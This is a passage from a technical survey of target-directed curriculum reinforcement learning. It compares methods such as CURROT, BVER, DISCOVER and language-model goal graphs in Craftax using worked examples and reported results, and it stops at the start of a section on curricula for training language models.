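This calculation depends on the width of the distributions. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean can move by only 0.05 per update, so covering the same distance takes eighty updates. For narrow targets, the researchers therefore kept the practice distribution artificially wide until it was near the target.

### What a target was worth

Klink and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a point must pass through a gate in a wall. The reward increases as the point approaches its destination beyond the wall, so an agent that trains only on the target task, a narrow gate off to one side, learns to stop in front of the wall. In one version the curriculum could vary the gate's position and width, and in another it could also vary the friction of the ground. In a third experiment, a robot arm had to catch balls thrown at a wide range of positions. The table gives final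 rewards, averaged over 20 runs, for proximal policy optimisation, one of the learning algorithms they tried.

| Curriculum | Gate, 2 parameters | Gate, 3 parameters | Ball-catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced | 8.94 | 8.45 | 53.9 |
| ALP-GMM | 5.23 | 2.43 | 46.5 |
| Goal GAN | 1.63 | 0.66 | 42.6 |
| Uniformly random tasks | 2.49 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Target tasks only | 2.37 | 2.40 | 22.1 |

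Adding the third parameter more than halved the scores of ALP-GMM and Goal GAN but hardly affected the self-paced agent. This is expected from the drone example, because each extra dimension makes the target a smaller part of what an undirected method has to cover. In the ball-catching task, where the target covers most of what the agent could practise, the methods' scores were much closer.

The advantage also depended on the learning algorithm. With soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, the two-parameter scores were 5.67 for the self-paced method, 5.11 for ALP-GMM and 4.99 for random tasks, but these differences are within the noise. When a simulated four-legged robot had to pass through the gate, Goal GAN also trained agents that got through.

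The score on the target is likely to fall at first in such a run. In a robot-arm task with obstacles, it dropped between about the 50th and 200th updates before it rose. By then the agent was practicing with small obstacles, and what it learned there transferred poorly to the large ones it would eventually face.

### When practice skips the middle

In the walker benchmark by Romac and colleagues, the self-paced method often did significantly worse than random practice. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* and found two flaws in the method that using normal distributions had hidden.

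One is that KL divergence takes no account of how similar two tasks are. It compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same task, so moving probability to a neighbouring task costs as much as moving it to a distant one. If we ignore performance, each update produces a mixture of the form

q ∝ μ^a · q_old^(1−a)

where a is between 0 and 1. Halfway between N(0,1) and N(4,1), this gives N(2,1), which is just what a designer would want. But suppose that practice is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is uniform between 4 and 5, with a tiny density of 0.0001 everywhere else. At a = 0.5, both of these regions have a relative density of √(1 × 0.0001) = 0.01, while everything between them stays at 0.0001. About 49% of practice is then on the old tasks, 49% on the target tasks, and 1.5% on the whole range in between. The agent gets almost none of the intermediate practice that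 a curriculum is meant to provide.

The other flaw is that the performance constraint applies only to the average. An agent that always succeeds on the old tasks and never on the target has an average success rate of 0.5 on an even mixture of the two. With δ = 0.5, the algorithm accepts this mixture, although the agent can learn nothing from either half. Changing the distance measure alone doesn't fix this. When Klink and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance but kept the average constraint, practice still split into very easy and very hard tasks.

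### Moving each task a short distance

Their method, CURROT, changes both parts:

minimise W(q, μ), subject to R(c) ≥ δ for every task c in q, and W(q, q_old) ≤ ε

W is a version of the Wasserstein distance that the setter's discriminator estimated. Here it is the square root of the average squared distance that tasks must move to turn one distribution into the other. The halfway point between the two uniform distributions is now a uniform distribution between 2 and 3. Moving from N(0,1) to N(4,1) in steps of 0.5 still takes eight updates. Moving between the two narrow distributions also takes eight, compared with eighty under KL divergence.

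The performance constraint now applies to every practice task, so an easy task can't compensate for an impossible one. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, describes the same two constraints with a δ that decreases over time. The decrease allows harder tasks even if the agent has stopped improving.

Solving this problem exactly is possible only in small worlds. The practical algorithm represents the practice distribution by a few hundred individual tasks and updates them as follows:

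1. It draws an equal number of tasks from the target distribution and pairs each practice task with a different target task, so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
2. It estimates the agent's return on any nearby task by averaging the results of past attempts, with more weight on attempts at similar tasks.
3. It moves each practice task towards its partner, by at most ε, to the closest point it can find where the estimated return is still at least δ.

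If the agent's return on a practice task has fallen below the threshold δ, the algorithm first replaces that task with a stored one on which the agent did well enough. The pairing took less than a fifth of a second in the experiments. The estimates in step 2 need no extra episodes, but their accuracy depends on the assumption that tasks with similar numbers have similar returns.

As a result, practice concentrates at the limit of the agent's ability, on the side nearest the target. Once practice reaches the target, it spreads out to match μ across the tasks the agent can do, and the rest of the practice stays at that limit.

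Klink and colleagues compared CURROT with a simpler method from 2022, GRADIENT, which computes the whole path from easy tasks to target tasks in advance. The agent's average return determines only when practice moves to the next point on the path, so GRADIENT doesn't need to estimate the return on individual tasks. The two methods performed about equally well except where many tasks were impossible, which GRADIENT can't avoid because its path is fixed.

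### CURROT against undirected methods

In the clearest comparison, a point must reach a given position within a given tolerance. The target tasks cover every position in a walled area at a tolerance of 0.05, though many positions are unreachable at that tolerance. The curriculum can raise the tolerance to as much as 18, which makes any goal trivial. CURROT had a higher success rate than every other curriculum tested, including ALP-GMM, Goal GAN and random tasks. Only an agent that practised solely on feasible, high-precision goals did better, and a designer would not know in advance which goals are feasible.

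The undirected methods were still practising with fairly loose tolerances at the end of training. They treated tolerance as one more dimension to cover, whereas CURROT used it to make hard goals temporarily easier. A designer who has a target can therefore add settings like tolerance more freely.

Klink and colleagues also gave the gate task two targets, one gate on the left and one on the right. CURROT and GRADIENT trained agents that passed reliably through both. Agents trained with the older self-paced method learned only one, because a single normal distribution can't cover two separate targets. ALP-GMM produced agents that behaved fairly well but less precisely, and agents trained with Goal GAN often crashed into the wall.

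In a third environment, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. A curriculum could start it from any of 81,920 situations, some with the door already open and the agent beside the box. All 20 runs with CURROT and all 20 with GRADIENT succeeded, while practising only the target situations succeeded in only some runs. Agents trained with the undirected methods tested here, which did not include ALP-GMM or Goal GAN, learned more slowly than agents that practised only the target situations. Prioritised level replay gave the target situations a smaller share of practice than the 18.75% they would get from random sampling.

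The researchers tuned most of the rival methods by grid search, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain these differences. But the target helped less in the walker benchmark, where it was uniform over all tracks and so favoured none of them. CURROT still had the best average in both difficulty settings, and its lead over ALP-GMM was statistically significant in one. This lead must come from how CURROT follows the limit of the agent's ability, rather than from information about which tracks the designer intended.

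### Choosing among goals already achieved

CURROT can propose a task without checking that it is possible. Ren and colleagues' hindsight goal generation avoids this by choosing practice goals only from states the agent has already reached. It counts poor performance at a goal as extra distance to the target instead of using a fixed threshold like δ.

MEGA, which Pitis and colleagues introduced in 2020, also takes goals from achieved states but picks those with a low density among everything the agent has achieved. It is similar to Skew-Fit, and both are undirected. An extension called OMEGA adds a target distribution of goals. The agent begins with rarely achieved goals, and target goals gradually replace them as the goals it achieves come to cover the target distribution.

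OMEGA uses the target to decide when to stop exploring, but not where to explore. The drone would still have to expand its reach in all directions before the handover, so OMEGA can't avoid exploring most of the 33,500 cells in that example. Once the target is within reach, OMEGA avoids practising rare but unwanted goals. It also needs no measure of distance to the target. This helps in a maze, where pursuing rarely achieved goals eventually leads the agent around a wall that blocks the straight path to the target.

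### Working backwards from the target

All these goal curricula change the agent's goal but keep its starting point. A reverse curriculum instead keeps the intended goal and starts the agent next to it, where even random actions often succeed, then moves the starting states farther away as the agent improves. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simple form of this idea when they started some episodes with the box already in the gripper.

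The best-known automatic version, by Florensa and colleagues (2017), finds new starting states by taking random actions from old ones and keeps those from which the agent sometimes succeeds. Every episode is then practice at reaching the intended goal. But the starting states may not spread towards the place where the agent will really begin, since the method doesn't guide them there.

Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, expand from both ends at once. Half of the practice begins at the real start and aims for intermediate goals, and half begins at intermediate states and aims for the real goal. One goal-conditioned agent learns from both. Their method, BVER, adapts a well-known technique from robot path planning, in which one search tree grows from the start and another from the goal until they meet. It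 runs this loop on each side:

1. It picks a point in the task space. Half the time the point is random, and half the time it comes from the states that the other side has already mastered.
2. It finds the stored state closest to that point and takes random actions from there to discover new states.
3. The agent practises with the new states as starts or goals.
4. The algorithm stores the states of intermediate difficulty and some mastered ones, and discards those that are still too hard.

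The random points in step 1 make the search spread outwards. The algorithm often picks stored states at the edge of the explored region, because they are the closest ones to large unexplored areas. The points from the other side pull the two searches together.

Two searches can cover fewer cells than one. If the drone's target is 20 cells away and both searches expand in all directions, each has to cover a ball of radius only 10. The two balls contain about 8,400 cells, a quarter of the 33,500 that a single search would cover. In six dimensions, the fraction would be 1/32.

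Pfammatter and colleagues measured how many training iterations the agent needed to succeed 75% of the time, averaged over five runs. These are four of their eight tasks.

| Task | Both ends | Goals growing from the start | Starts growing from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-shaped maze | 800 | 1,100 | never |
| Moving a ring from one peg to another | 120 | never | never |
| Climbing onto a 0.7 m box | 3,800 | never | 3,800 |
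| Climbing down from a 0.7 m box | 400 | 600 | 2,800 |

The box results show that the better direction depends on the task. A four-legged robot that moves at random on top of a box may fall off, but one on the ground will hardly ever get onto the box by accident. The search that begins on top therefore crosses the edge much sooner, whether the top is the start or the goal. If both searches run, the designer doesn't have to know beforehand which direction is better.

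In the ring task, the 2017 reverse curriculum spread its starting states into the open space above the pegs instead of towards the starting peg. BVER reached 95% success on this task in about 150 iterations, a quarter as many as random starts and goals needed. Only BVER learned to climb the 0.7 m box without a demonstration, but methods that used one needed less than half as many iterations. BVER also learned four terrains scanned from real environments, with success rates from 60% to 91%, while an agent that practised only the target succeeded on none of them.

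Among methods that use no demonstration, BVER was compared only with the 2017 reverse curriculum, random starts and goals, and practice on the target alone. It was not compared with goal curricula such as Goal GAN or hindsight goal generation, so the experiments don't show that it is better than those. The ablations are stronger evidence because they change only the direction of search.

Working backwards also requires more of the environment than a goal curriculum does. The simulator must be able to place the agent in any stored state, and the designer must supply a complete goal state. The actions also have to be roughly reversible. If a robot can fall off a cliff but can't climb it, random actions from a goal at the top will produce starting states at the bottom, from which the robot can't reach the goal. BVER drops these states only after the agent has failed to reach the goal from them.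 Pfammatter and colleagues tested BVER only in simulation, and its random searches added about 28% to the training time.

### Matching visits to a target

A designer can also apply a target distribution within the episode, to the states that the agent visits. This is the idea of state marginal matching, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019. The designer specifies how often the agent should be in each state, p*(s), and the algorithm estimates how often it currently is, ρ(s). The reward is

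r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

If the agent should spend 10% of its time in the kitchen but spends 1% there, it gets a reward of log(0.10/0.01) = 2.3 for each step in the kitchen. If it spends 20% there, the reward is −0.7 per step. The average reward is −KL(ρ ‖ p*), which is highest when the agent's state distribution ρ matches the target distribution p*. The reward for a state changes as the agent's behavior changes, so the algorithm has to keep updating its estimate of ρ.

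Suppose that the designer has no preference and makes p* uniform over N states. Then p*(s) = 1/N, and

r(s) = −log ρ(s) − log N

The second term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best when episodes have a fixed length. This leaves a bonus for rarely visited states. Novelty seeking is therefore the special case of state marginal matching that weights all states equally, much as ALP-GMM weights all tasks equally.

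A non-uniform target doesn't always guide the agent. If p* puts most of its weight on one distant room and spreads the rest evenly, every state outside the room has the same value of p*. Until the agent finds the room, differences in its reward depend only on ρ, so it explores like any novelty-seeking agent. To guide it there, the designer would have to know a route to the room and make p* increase along it.

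### Nearby tasks that are hard to reach

CURROT, hindsight goal generation and BVER all use a distance between tasks, usually the straight-line distance between the numbers that describe them. Klink and colleagues tested how much the choice of distance matters in a 20 × 20 grid where the agent has to go around a long wall. They ran CURROT and GRADIENT with three ways of measuring the distance between goals and recorded the final return on the target over 20 runs. To isolate the effect of the distance, they solved each method's optimisation problem exactly.

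| Distance between two goals | CURROT | GRADIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path around the wall | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in the best achievable return | 0 | 0.55 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.01 |

Both methods worked with the right distance and failed almost completely with the straight-line distance, which passes through the wall. CURROT also did poorly when distance was measured as the difference in best achievable return. Two goals equally far from the start in opposite directions have the same best return, so the distance between them is zero, although the agent needs different actions to reach them. Forcing CURROT to practise a wider variety of goals raised its score with this distance to about 0.4, but its score with the straight-line distance stayed at zero.

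Finding the shortest path requires a map. In the task with the key and the door, Klink and colleagues designed a distance by hand that includes the walk to the key and the detour through the doorway, which they could do because they knew how the key and the door work. BVER also uses straight-line distance, but only to choose where its random searches begin. The searches can't pass through walls, so a bad distance does less damage. When all the points in step 1 came from the other side and none were chosen at random, BVER still took almost twice as long in the N-shaped maze, probably because the walls block the direct way between the two ends.

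Klink and colleagues also tried measuring the distance between two goals by the difference between the current agent's returns on them, which changes as the agent learns. CURROT learned more slowly with this distance than with the shortest path, but it learned reliably and did not need a map.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, train a network to provide the distance. It reads the states, actions and rewards from an attempt at a task and compresses them into a short list of numbers z, from which other networks must predict the rewards and next states. Tasks that lead to similar experiences should then have similar z, even if their descriptions differ. The distance between two tasks is the straight-line distance between their values of z. To create a practice task, the method, ACRL, computes

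z′ = α · z_target + (1 − α) · z

for a task on which the agent does well, with α here setting how far to move, and another network turns z′ back into a task description.

ACRL was tested in eight grid mazes with walls and, in some cases, lava, keys and locked doors. It reached a return of 0.75 on the target sooner than CURROT, ALP-GMM, Goal GAN and random practice, averaged over five runs. In one maze, CURROT's practice goals clustered against the wall nearest the target, while ACRL's moved through the gap to the target.

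This comparison gives less support to learned distances than it appears to. CURROT used straight-line distance, which Klink and colleagues had already shown to fail in a maze, so the experiment didn't test whether a learned distance is as good as the shortest path. ACRL also drew three quarters of its practice tasks uniformly at random and a quarter from its curriculum. The random tasks may have compensated for mistakes in its curriculum, although random practice alone was slower.

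A more basic difficulty is that z comes from attempts at the task. Wen and colleagues note that interpolation needs at least one successful attempt at the target, because a failed one doesn't give a meaningful z_target. Until then, the algorithm estimates the target's z from the best attempt so far, picks the mastered tasks that seem closest to it, and adds random noise to their descriptions. If the agent has never got past the first door, the target's z describes an agent wandering around the first room. The learned distance is therefore least reliable before the first success, when the agent most needs a curriculum. Path lengths are a better choice when the designer can compute them.

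## Picking practice goals by their relevance to the target

Even path length is only a proxy for how much practice on one task will help with another. Some methods try to estimate this benefit directly. The estimate matters most before the agent has succeeded at the target, when there is the least evidence to base it on.

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), started from the effect of a single update. If the agent practises task c once, its performance on the target changes by approximately

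η · ⟨ g(c), g(target) ⟩

where η is the size of the update and g(c) is the direction in which the network's parameters must move to do better on c. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two directions agree. Practice on c therefore helps if the changes that improve c also improve the target. For a very simple agent, which makes one choice between a right and a wrong action, this product splits into three factors:

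score(c) = p(1−p) · p*(1−p*) · similarity(c, target)

Here p is the success rate on c and p* is the success rate on the target. If p is 0.5, p* is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.25 × 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.018. But if the agent has never achieved the target, the middle factor is zero, so every score is zero and the scores can't rank the practice goals. Weighted learning progress has the same problem. The practical algorithm, ProCuRL-Target, takes its success rates from a value network, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so it probably still gets some guidance before the agent first achieves the target.

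On a sparse-reward version of the gate task with one target, agents trained with this method succeeded sooner, averaged over 25 runs, than with any other curriculum tested, though CURROT and GRADIENT caught up. On a mixture of six kinds of grid puzzle, the method outperformed all the other curricula by a wide margin. In that experiment, however, the designers supplied much of the information about relevance themselves, because they described each task by eight skills it might require and treated two tasks as less similar the more skills they differed on.

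### How DISCOVER scores a goal

DISCOVER, a 2025 method by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, estimates how many steps the agent would need to get from each candidate goal to the target, instead of multiplying by success at the target. The candidates are states the agent has already reached, so none of them is impossible.

The agent gets a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches its goal, so the value V(s, g) is roughly minus the number of steps from state s to goal g. DISCOVER trains six networks, called critics, to predict this value, each starting from different random weights. It uses the average of their predictions as V and the standard deviation as σ, which is small for goals the agent has often practised and large for those it has rarely met.

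The algorithm picks the candidate with the highest value of

score(g) = α · [ V(s₀, g) + β·σ(s₀, g) ] + (1−α) · [ V(g, g*) + β·σ(g, g*) ]

where s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target. V(s₀, g) measures achievability, since a goal that takes few steps to reach is one the agent can reach. σ(s₀, g) measures novelty. The second bracket measures relevance, and it is high if the critics predict a short way from g to the target or are unsure how long the way is. The uncertainty bonus should stop the algorithm from ruling out a direction because of one bad early estimate.

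Suppose β = 1 and the agent has three candidates:

| Goal | From the start: V, σ | To the target: V, σ | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20, 0 | −60, 5 | −20 | −37.5 | −51.5 |
| B | −30, 14 | −95, 3 | −16 | −54 | −84.4 |
| C | −35, 10 | −45, 8 | −25 | −31 | −35.8 |

At α = 1 the target has no influence, and the rule picks B because the critics disagree about it most. At α = 0.5 it picks C. A route to the target through B would take about 30 + 95 = 125 steps, compared with 80 through either A or C. The rule picks C over A only because the critics disagree more about C.

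Ties like this are common, because every goal on the shortest route to the target has the same total. If the target is 100 steps away, then ignoring uncertainty, a goal 20 steps along the route and a goal 60 steps along it both score −50 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 they score −74 and −42. Each step forward along the route adds 1 − 2α to the score, so the rule favours progress only if α is below one half. If α is too close to zero, however, whether the agent can reach the goal again has little effect on the score.

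### A sense of direction before the first success

The critics have to predict V(g, g*) for a target the agent has never reached. Hindsight relabelling makes this possible. In 70% of the training data, the goal is a state the agent reached later in the same episode, so the critics learn from many pairs of states how long it takes to get from one to the other, and they extrapolate to the target.

Early extrapolations are not very informative. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues plotted the critics' predictions during training, the value towards the target was low everywhere at first and rose only once the agent had found states nearer to the target. Discounting probably contributes. With their discount factor of 0.99, a goal n steps away has a value of −100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is −63 for 100 steps, −87 for 200 and −95 for 300. Getting 100 steps closer therefore raises the value by 24 from 200 steps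 away but by only 8 from 300, so small errors can hide the direction of a distant target. Novelty has to drive exploration until the estimates improve. In the ant maze, the agent first practised goals in many directions and then concentrated on the region that led to the target.

In return, the designer doesn't have to supply a map. A straight-line distance ignores walls, which is why CURROT failed in a grid world. A critic that has learned how many steps it takes to get around a wall gives a low value to goals behind it, however close they are in a straight line. The method depends on how well the critics generalise, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues name as a limitation.

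### Adjusting α, and a sign to check

The right α changes during training, so the algorithm adjusts it to keep the agent achieving about half of its practice goals. If p_t is the fraction achieved over the last 64 to 128 episodes and p* is now the desired fraction, the paper prints the update as

α ← α + 0.01 · (p_t − p*), clipped to between 0 and 1.

The printed formula contradicts the text beside it, which says that α should rise when the agent achieves too few of its goals. If the agent achieves 30% and the desired fraction is 50%, the formula lowers α by 0.002. A lower α gives less weight to achievability, so the goals get harder, the agent fails more often, and α falls further.

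The paper's ablation supports the text. The algorithm picked goals that were too hard with α fixed at 0 and too easy with α fixed at 0.5, so a struggling agent needs a higher α. The average α in the experiments was also consistent with the text, starting at 0, rising to about 0.15 and then falling once the agents could reach the target. An implementation should therefore use p* − p_t.

Every version that adjusted α did better in the ant mazes than both fixed values, and a desired fraction of 50% worked best. Difficulty therefore determines how ambitious the next practice goal should be, and the relevance term determines where it is.

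### A bound without the volume

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also prove a limit on how long the agent needs before it can achieve the target. Under simplifying assumptions, and for α below one half, the number of episodes N satisfies with high probability

N ≤ Õ( D·d² / [ α · (1−2α)² · (1−α)³ · κ³ ] )

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. D is the number of steps from the start to the target by the best route, d is the number of features needed to describe the values, and κ is how far the agent's reach extends beyond a goal it has practised. Doubling D doubles the bound, and halving κ multiplies it by eight. The volume of the goal space, which made undirected exploration so slow in the drone example, doesn't appear.

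The proof rests on four main assumptions:

- The true values V(s₀, g) and V(g, g*) are weighted sums of d known features of the goal.
- Every practice goal that the agent achieves gives it noisy information about both values.
- The best route from any goal to the target passes only through states that can themselves serve as goals.
- Once the agent has practised a goal, it can reach every goal within (1−α)κ steps of it with a probability of at least α.

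The second assumption is the most demanding. An agent that has practised walking to a doorway has learned something about the way from the start to the doorway, but the theorem assumes it has also gained information about the way from the doorway to a target it has never seen. Diaz-Bone and colleagues call this a condition on generalisation and say that an agent that can't generalise in this way may never reach the target.

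The bound can also depend on the volume of the space through d. If the values have no simple pattern and each cell needs its own feature, d is the number of cells, and the bound grows with the square of the volume. The theorem therefore supports DISCOVER only where a few features of the goals are enough to predict the distances between them, as in a fairly open space.

The formula also gives a best value for α, about 0.12. At α = 0.4, the bound is about 14 times as large as at that value. In experiments, the adjustment rule produced an average α of 0.15, which is close to the theoretical optimum, though a worst-case bound for linear values may not be very informative about neural networks.

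### What DISCOVER achieved

The experiments cover three kinds of task, each in a simple and a hard version, with ten runs per method. A simulated four-legged ant had to walk through a maze to a given place, a robot arm had to move a cube to a given position, sometimes past obstacles, and a point had to navigate randomly generated mazes with varying numbers of dimensions.

DISCOVER was compared with four other ways of choosing goals. The first always set the target as the goal and used hindsight relabelling. The second sampled evenly across the goals achieved so far, and the third, MEGA, picked the rarest of them. The fourth used DISCOVER's formula without the relevance bracket. This last comparison is the most informative because nothing else differs.

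DISCOVER learned the targets faster than all four, and the gap was widest on the hard versions. In the two-dimensional maze, the undirected methods eventually reached a 10% success rate on the target. Above three dimensions they consistently failed to reach that rate within 50 million steps, while DISCOVER reached it in mazes of up to six dimensions. In the arm task, some undirected methods did worse than using no curriculum and setting the target as the goal every time. The arm can move the cube almost anywhere, and these methods practiced moving it to positions that had nothing to do with the target.

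Even a rough sense of the target's direction can help an agent choose practice goals. In one test, the researchers replaced the critics' estimate of relevance with the straight-line distance to the target, and added random noise to the target's position before choosing each goal. With a lot of noise, the agent still solved mazes that the undirected methods failed to solve. This makes sense in a space with many dimensions. With six, for example, knowing only whether each coordinate should go up or down rules out 63/64 of the directions the agent might explore.

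Prior knowledge made exploration in the hard ant maze only marginally faster than starting from nothing. The researchers tried the straight-line distance without noise, as well as a critic trained beforehand on a simple point moving through the same maze. The agent with the pre-trained critic did explore almost only in the right direction. The researchers also ran several established algorithms that have no practice goals, including some with curiosity bonuses, and none reached the targets even in the simple versions.

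One ablation separates the tested algorithm from the one in the theorem. The bonus for uncertain direction, σ(g, g*), had no significant benefit at any weight, so the researchers used σ(s₀, g) in its place in all their other experiments. The score then reduces to

α·V(s₀, g) + (1−α)·V(g, g*) + β·σ(s₀, g)

In the worked example, C still has the highest score at α = 0.5, with −30 against −40 for A and −48.5 for B. But the proof uses the original bonus to stop the agent from trusting a wrong direction, and the experiments give no evidence that the bonus does this.

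The results are strong evidence that choosing intermediate goals with the target in mind helps. They don't show that DISCOVER is the best way to do this, because it wasn't compared with other methods that do so, such as CURROT and hindsight goal generation. Training six critics also requires extra computation that grows with the size of the networks, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues expect this to be a problem for large language models.

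### Asking a language model which goals help which

A critic can learn that a doorway lies on the way to a room because the agent passes through the doorway before it reaches the room. Learning from experience that a wooden pickaxe matters for placing a furnace is harder if the agent has never made either, though a person who has read the game's rules knows it immediately.

Pappalardo and colleagues' analysis of greedy learning progress had shown that the best task to practice depends on how practicing it affects other tasks and later learning. They use a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to estimate these effects before training, with no extra episodes. Their procedure for Craftax has four parts.

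A language model builds a graph of which goals help with which others. It receives descriptions of the game, the agent and the training, together with blocks of goals. For each ordered pair, it judges whether learning goal s would make the agent better at goal t or make later practice on t more productive. The model does this five times with the goals in a different order, and the strength of the link from s to t is the fraction of repetitions in which it includes that link. The model is instructed to judge effects on learning. A requirement in the game's rules counts as evidence of such an effect but isn't enough to establish one.

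**Downstream potential.** The algorithm turns the graph into a number for each goal m:

D(m) = Σ w(t) · max [ 0.3^(number of links) · product of their strengths ]

The sum runs over all other goals t, and the maximum is over routes from m to t with one or two links. Links to goals that the agent already achieves at least 90% of the time no longer count.

Suppose the furnace is the only goal with weight. If four of five repetitions link the wooden pickaxe to the furnace, the pickaxe has a potential of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If all five link collecting wood to the pickaxe and none links it directly to the furnace, collecting wood has a potential of 0.3² × 1 × 0.8 = 0.072. Planting a sapling has no direct or indirect link to the furnace, so its potential is zero.

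**Combination with learning progress.** The score for choosing practice goals is

score(m) = √|learning progress on m| · [ w(m) + D(m) ]

after rescaling that makes the two terms in brackets comparable. Plain weighted learning progress has only w(m) in the brackets. With D(m) added, progress on the pickaxe counts even before the agent improves at the furnace. If the learning progress is 0.04 on the pickaxe and 0.25 on saplings, the pickaxe scores 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 before rescaling and saplings still score zero.

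**Feasibility.** Learning progress can't show when a goal the agent has never achieved becomes worth trying. For every goal, the language model therefore also lists up to three others that the agent should be able to achieve first, or marks the goal as learnable from scratch. A goal's feasibility is a weighted average of the agent's current success rates on the listed goals. For example, if the goals listed for the furnace are "obtain a wood pickaxe" (success rate 0.6) and "have at least 1 stone" (success rate 0.2), weighted equally, its feasibility is 0.4. For goals with a success rate of 5% or less, a second score uses feasibility in place of learning progress.

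The curriculum bases 80% of its choices on the first score and 10% on the second, and makes the remaining 10% at random. Going by the batch sizes in the paper, building both graphs takes 480 language model queries in total, and training needs no language model after that. However, the designer has to write a long prompt explaining the rules of Craftax, including its recipes, the damage each weapon does and the creatures on each floor.

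### The Craftax test

The researchers used four of their 256 goals as targets, one at a time: reaching the Dungeon (the first floor below ground), defeating a skeleton, holding 64 pieces of wood at once, and placing a furnace. They ran each method five times, with each run lasting about 1.5 billion steps, or 720 rounds of choosing practice goals. The table gives the average final success rate on the target.

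| Target | Practice on the target only | Weighted learning progress | With both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Skeleton | 0% | about the same as with the graphs | 67% |

For the skeleton, the agent reached a 50% success rate sooner with the graphs than with learning progress in all five pairs of runs, but the final results were similar. An agent can meet a skeleton without a long chain of preparations, so estimating relevance probably helps less there.

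The clearest example of the method is the target of collecting 64 pieces of wood. In the best run for this target, the curriculum concentrated on smaller amounts while the agent had never collected 64, then shifted to the target as the agent became reliable at those amounts. Without the first graph, the curriculum had no basis to favor collecting 32 pieces of wood over seeing a cow.

Of the two graphs, the one behind downstream potential contributed most of the improvement. Adding it alone to learning progress improved results on all four targets, and no method without it had any success on wood or the furnace by the end. Feasibility made some improvements come earlier but delayed those on the furnace, and it didn't consistently raise the final success rate.

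With all the weight on one target, weighted learning progress chooses the other goals at random, so the comparison may have been unfair to it. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore gave the target half of the weight and spread the rest evenly over the other 255 goals, so that learning progress could guide practice on any goal. The agent learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still not as fast as with the graphs. But it did worse on the Dungeon and still had no success on wood or the furnace. Evidently, measuring progress on other goals is not enough without information about which of them are relevant to the target.

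### How much of the gain came from relevance

A curriculum that concentrates on a few goals might beat one that spreads its practice over many, even if it picks those few arbitrarily. To test this, Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the goal labels in the first graph, leaving its shape and the second graph unchanged. After the shuffle, "see a bat" might have the links that "obtain a wood pickaxe" had before.

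The shuffled version kept some of the benefit. In the successful runs, the shuffled graphs still gave a high potential to a useful goal, which was approaching the ladder for the Dungeon and obtaining a wooden pickaxe for the furnace. This explanation fits the idea that relevance is what counts, and it suggests that a graph with many errors can still help if it contains one or two of the right links. But the researchers found it by looking at the runs that had succeeded, and five runs per target are too few to measure precisely how much of the gain came from the language model's knowledge.

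The size of the gain is uncertain too. On the Dungeon target, the mean success rate was 44%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between runs. The mean was only 11% after two thirds of the training. The result also depended on the settings. With routes of only one link, the agent learned faster at first but finished at 16%, and with routes of up to three links it finished at 54%. Raising or lowering the weight of downstream potential reduced the result to about 25%. All of these results beat the 2% from learning progress, and the researchers had not tuned the settings of the new components, so the improvement over learning progress is more certain than the 44% figure.

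The choice of targets may overstate how widely the method works. The researchers first ran each of five methods once on every candidate target, and kept a target only if at least one method had some success at the end. They dropped two candidates, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone sword, and counted the trial runs for the other four in the final results. This was a reasonable way to save computing time, since a target that no method reaches can't distinguish between them. But a designer with a new hard target will probably fail more often than the table suggests.

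### When every goal counts equally

Relevance should matter less if the designer wants the agent to learn everything, because no practice is wasted on unwanted goals. Pappalardo and colleagues tested this by giving all 256 goals the same weight and training for about 3 billion steps. With or without graphs, choosing goals by learning progress beat random practice and a rule that prefers goals of intermediate difficulty. Adding the graphs helped modestly early on, but the two methods had similar success rates by the end, and about 94% of the goals achieved with one were also achieved with the other.

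The difference was larger for a second kind of agent, which could use learned skills as subroutines. While pursuing one goal, this agent can call another that it already achieves at least a third of the time. It then acts as if that were its goal for 32 steps before returning to the original one. An agent that can collect wood can therefore use that skill when it needs wood for a pickaxe, instead of relearning it under the new goal.

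When the agent could use subroutines, its average success rate over all the goals was 31.3% with the graphs and 25.5% with learning progress alone, over five runs. It had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals with the graphs and 31.6% without them, a difference of about 25 goals. Predicting which goals are prerequisites helps more when the agent can reuse those prerequisites directly. Because the value of a relevance estimate depends on the agent as well as the target, the researchers had the language model build a separate pair of graphs for each kind of agent.

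## Difficulty and targets in the training of language models

In the Craftax experiments, a language model helped choose what another agent practised. Since 2025, researchers have also built curricula for language models themselves. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution to a maths or programming problem, and a program checks the answer or runs the code against tests. The reward is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it doesn't.

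Many of the algorithms used to train language models sample several solutions to each problem and reinforce those that score above the average. If one of eight solutions is correct, the average is 1/8, so the correct one scores 7/8 above it. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, they all score the average and the model learns nothing. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions that a model always or never solves. People therefore have to keep producing new questions of suitable difficulty.

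### Rewarding a proposer for difficulty

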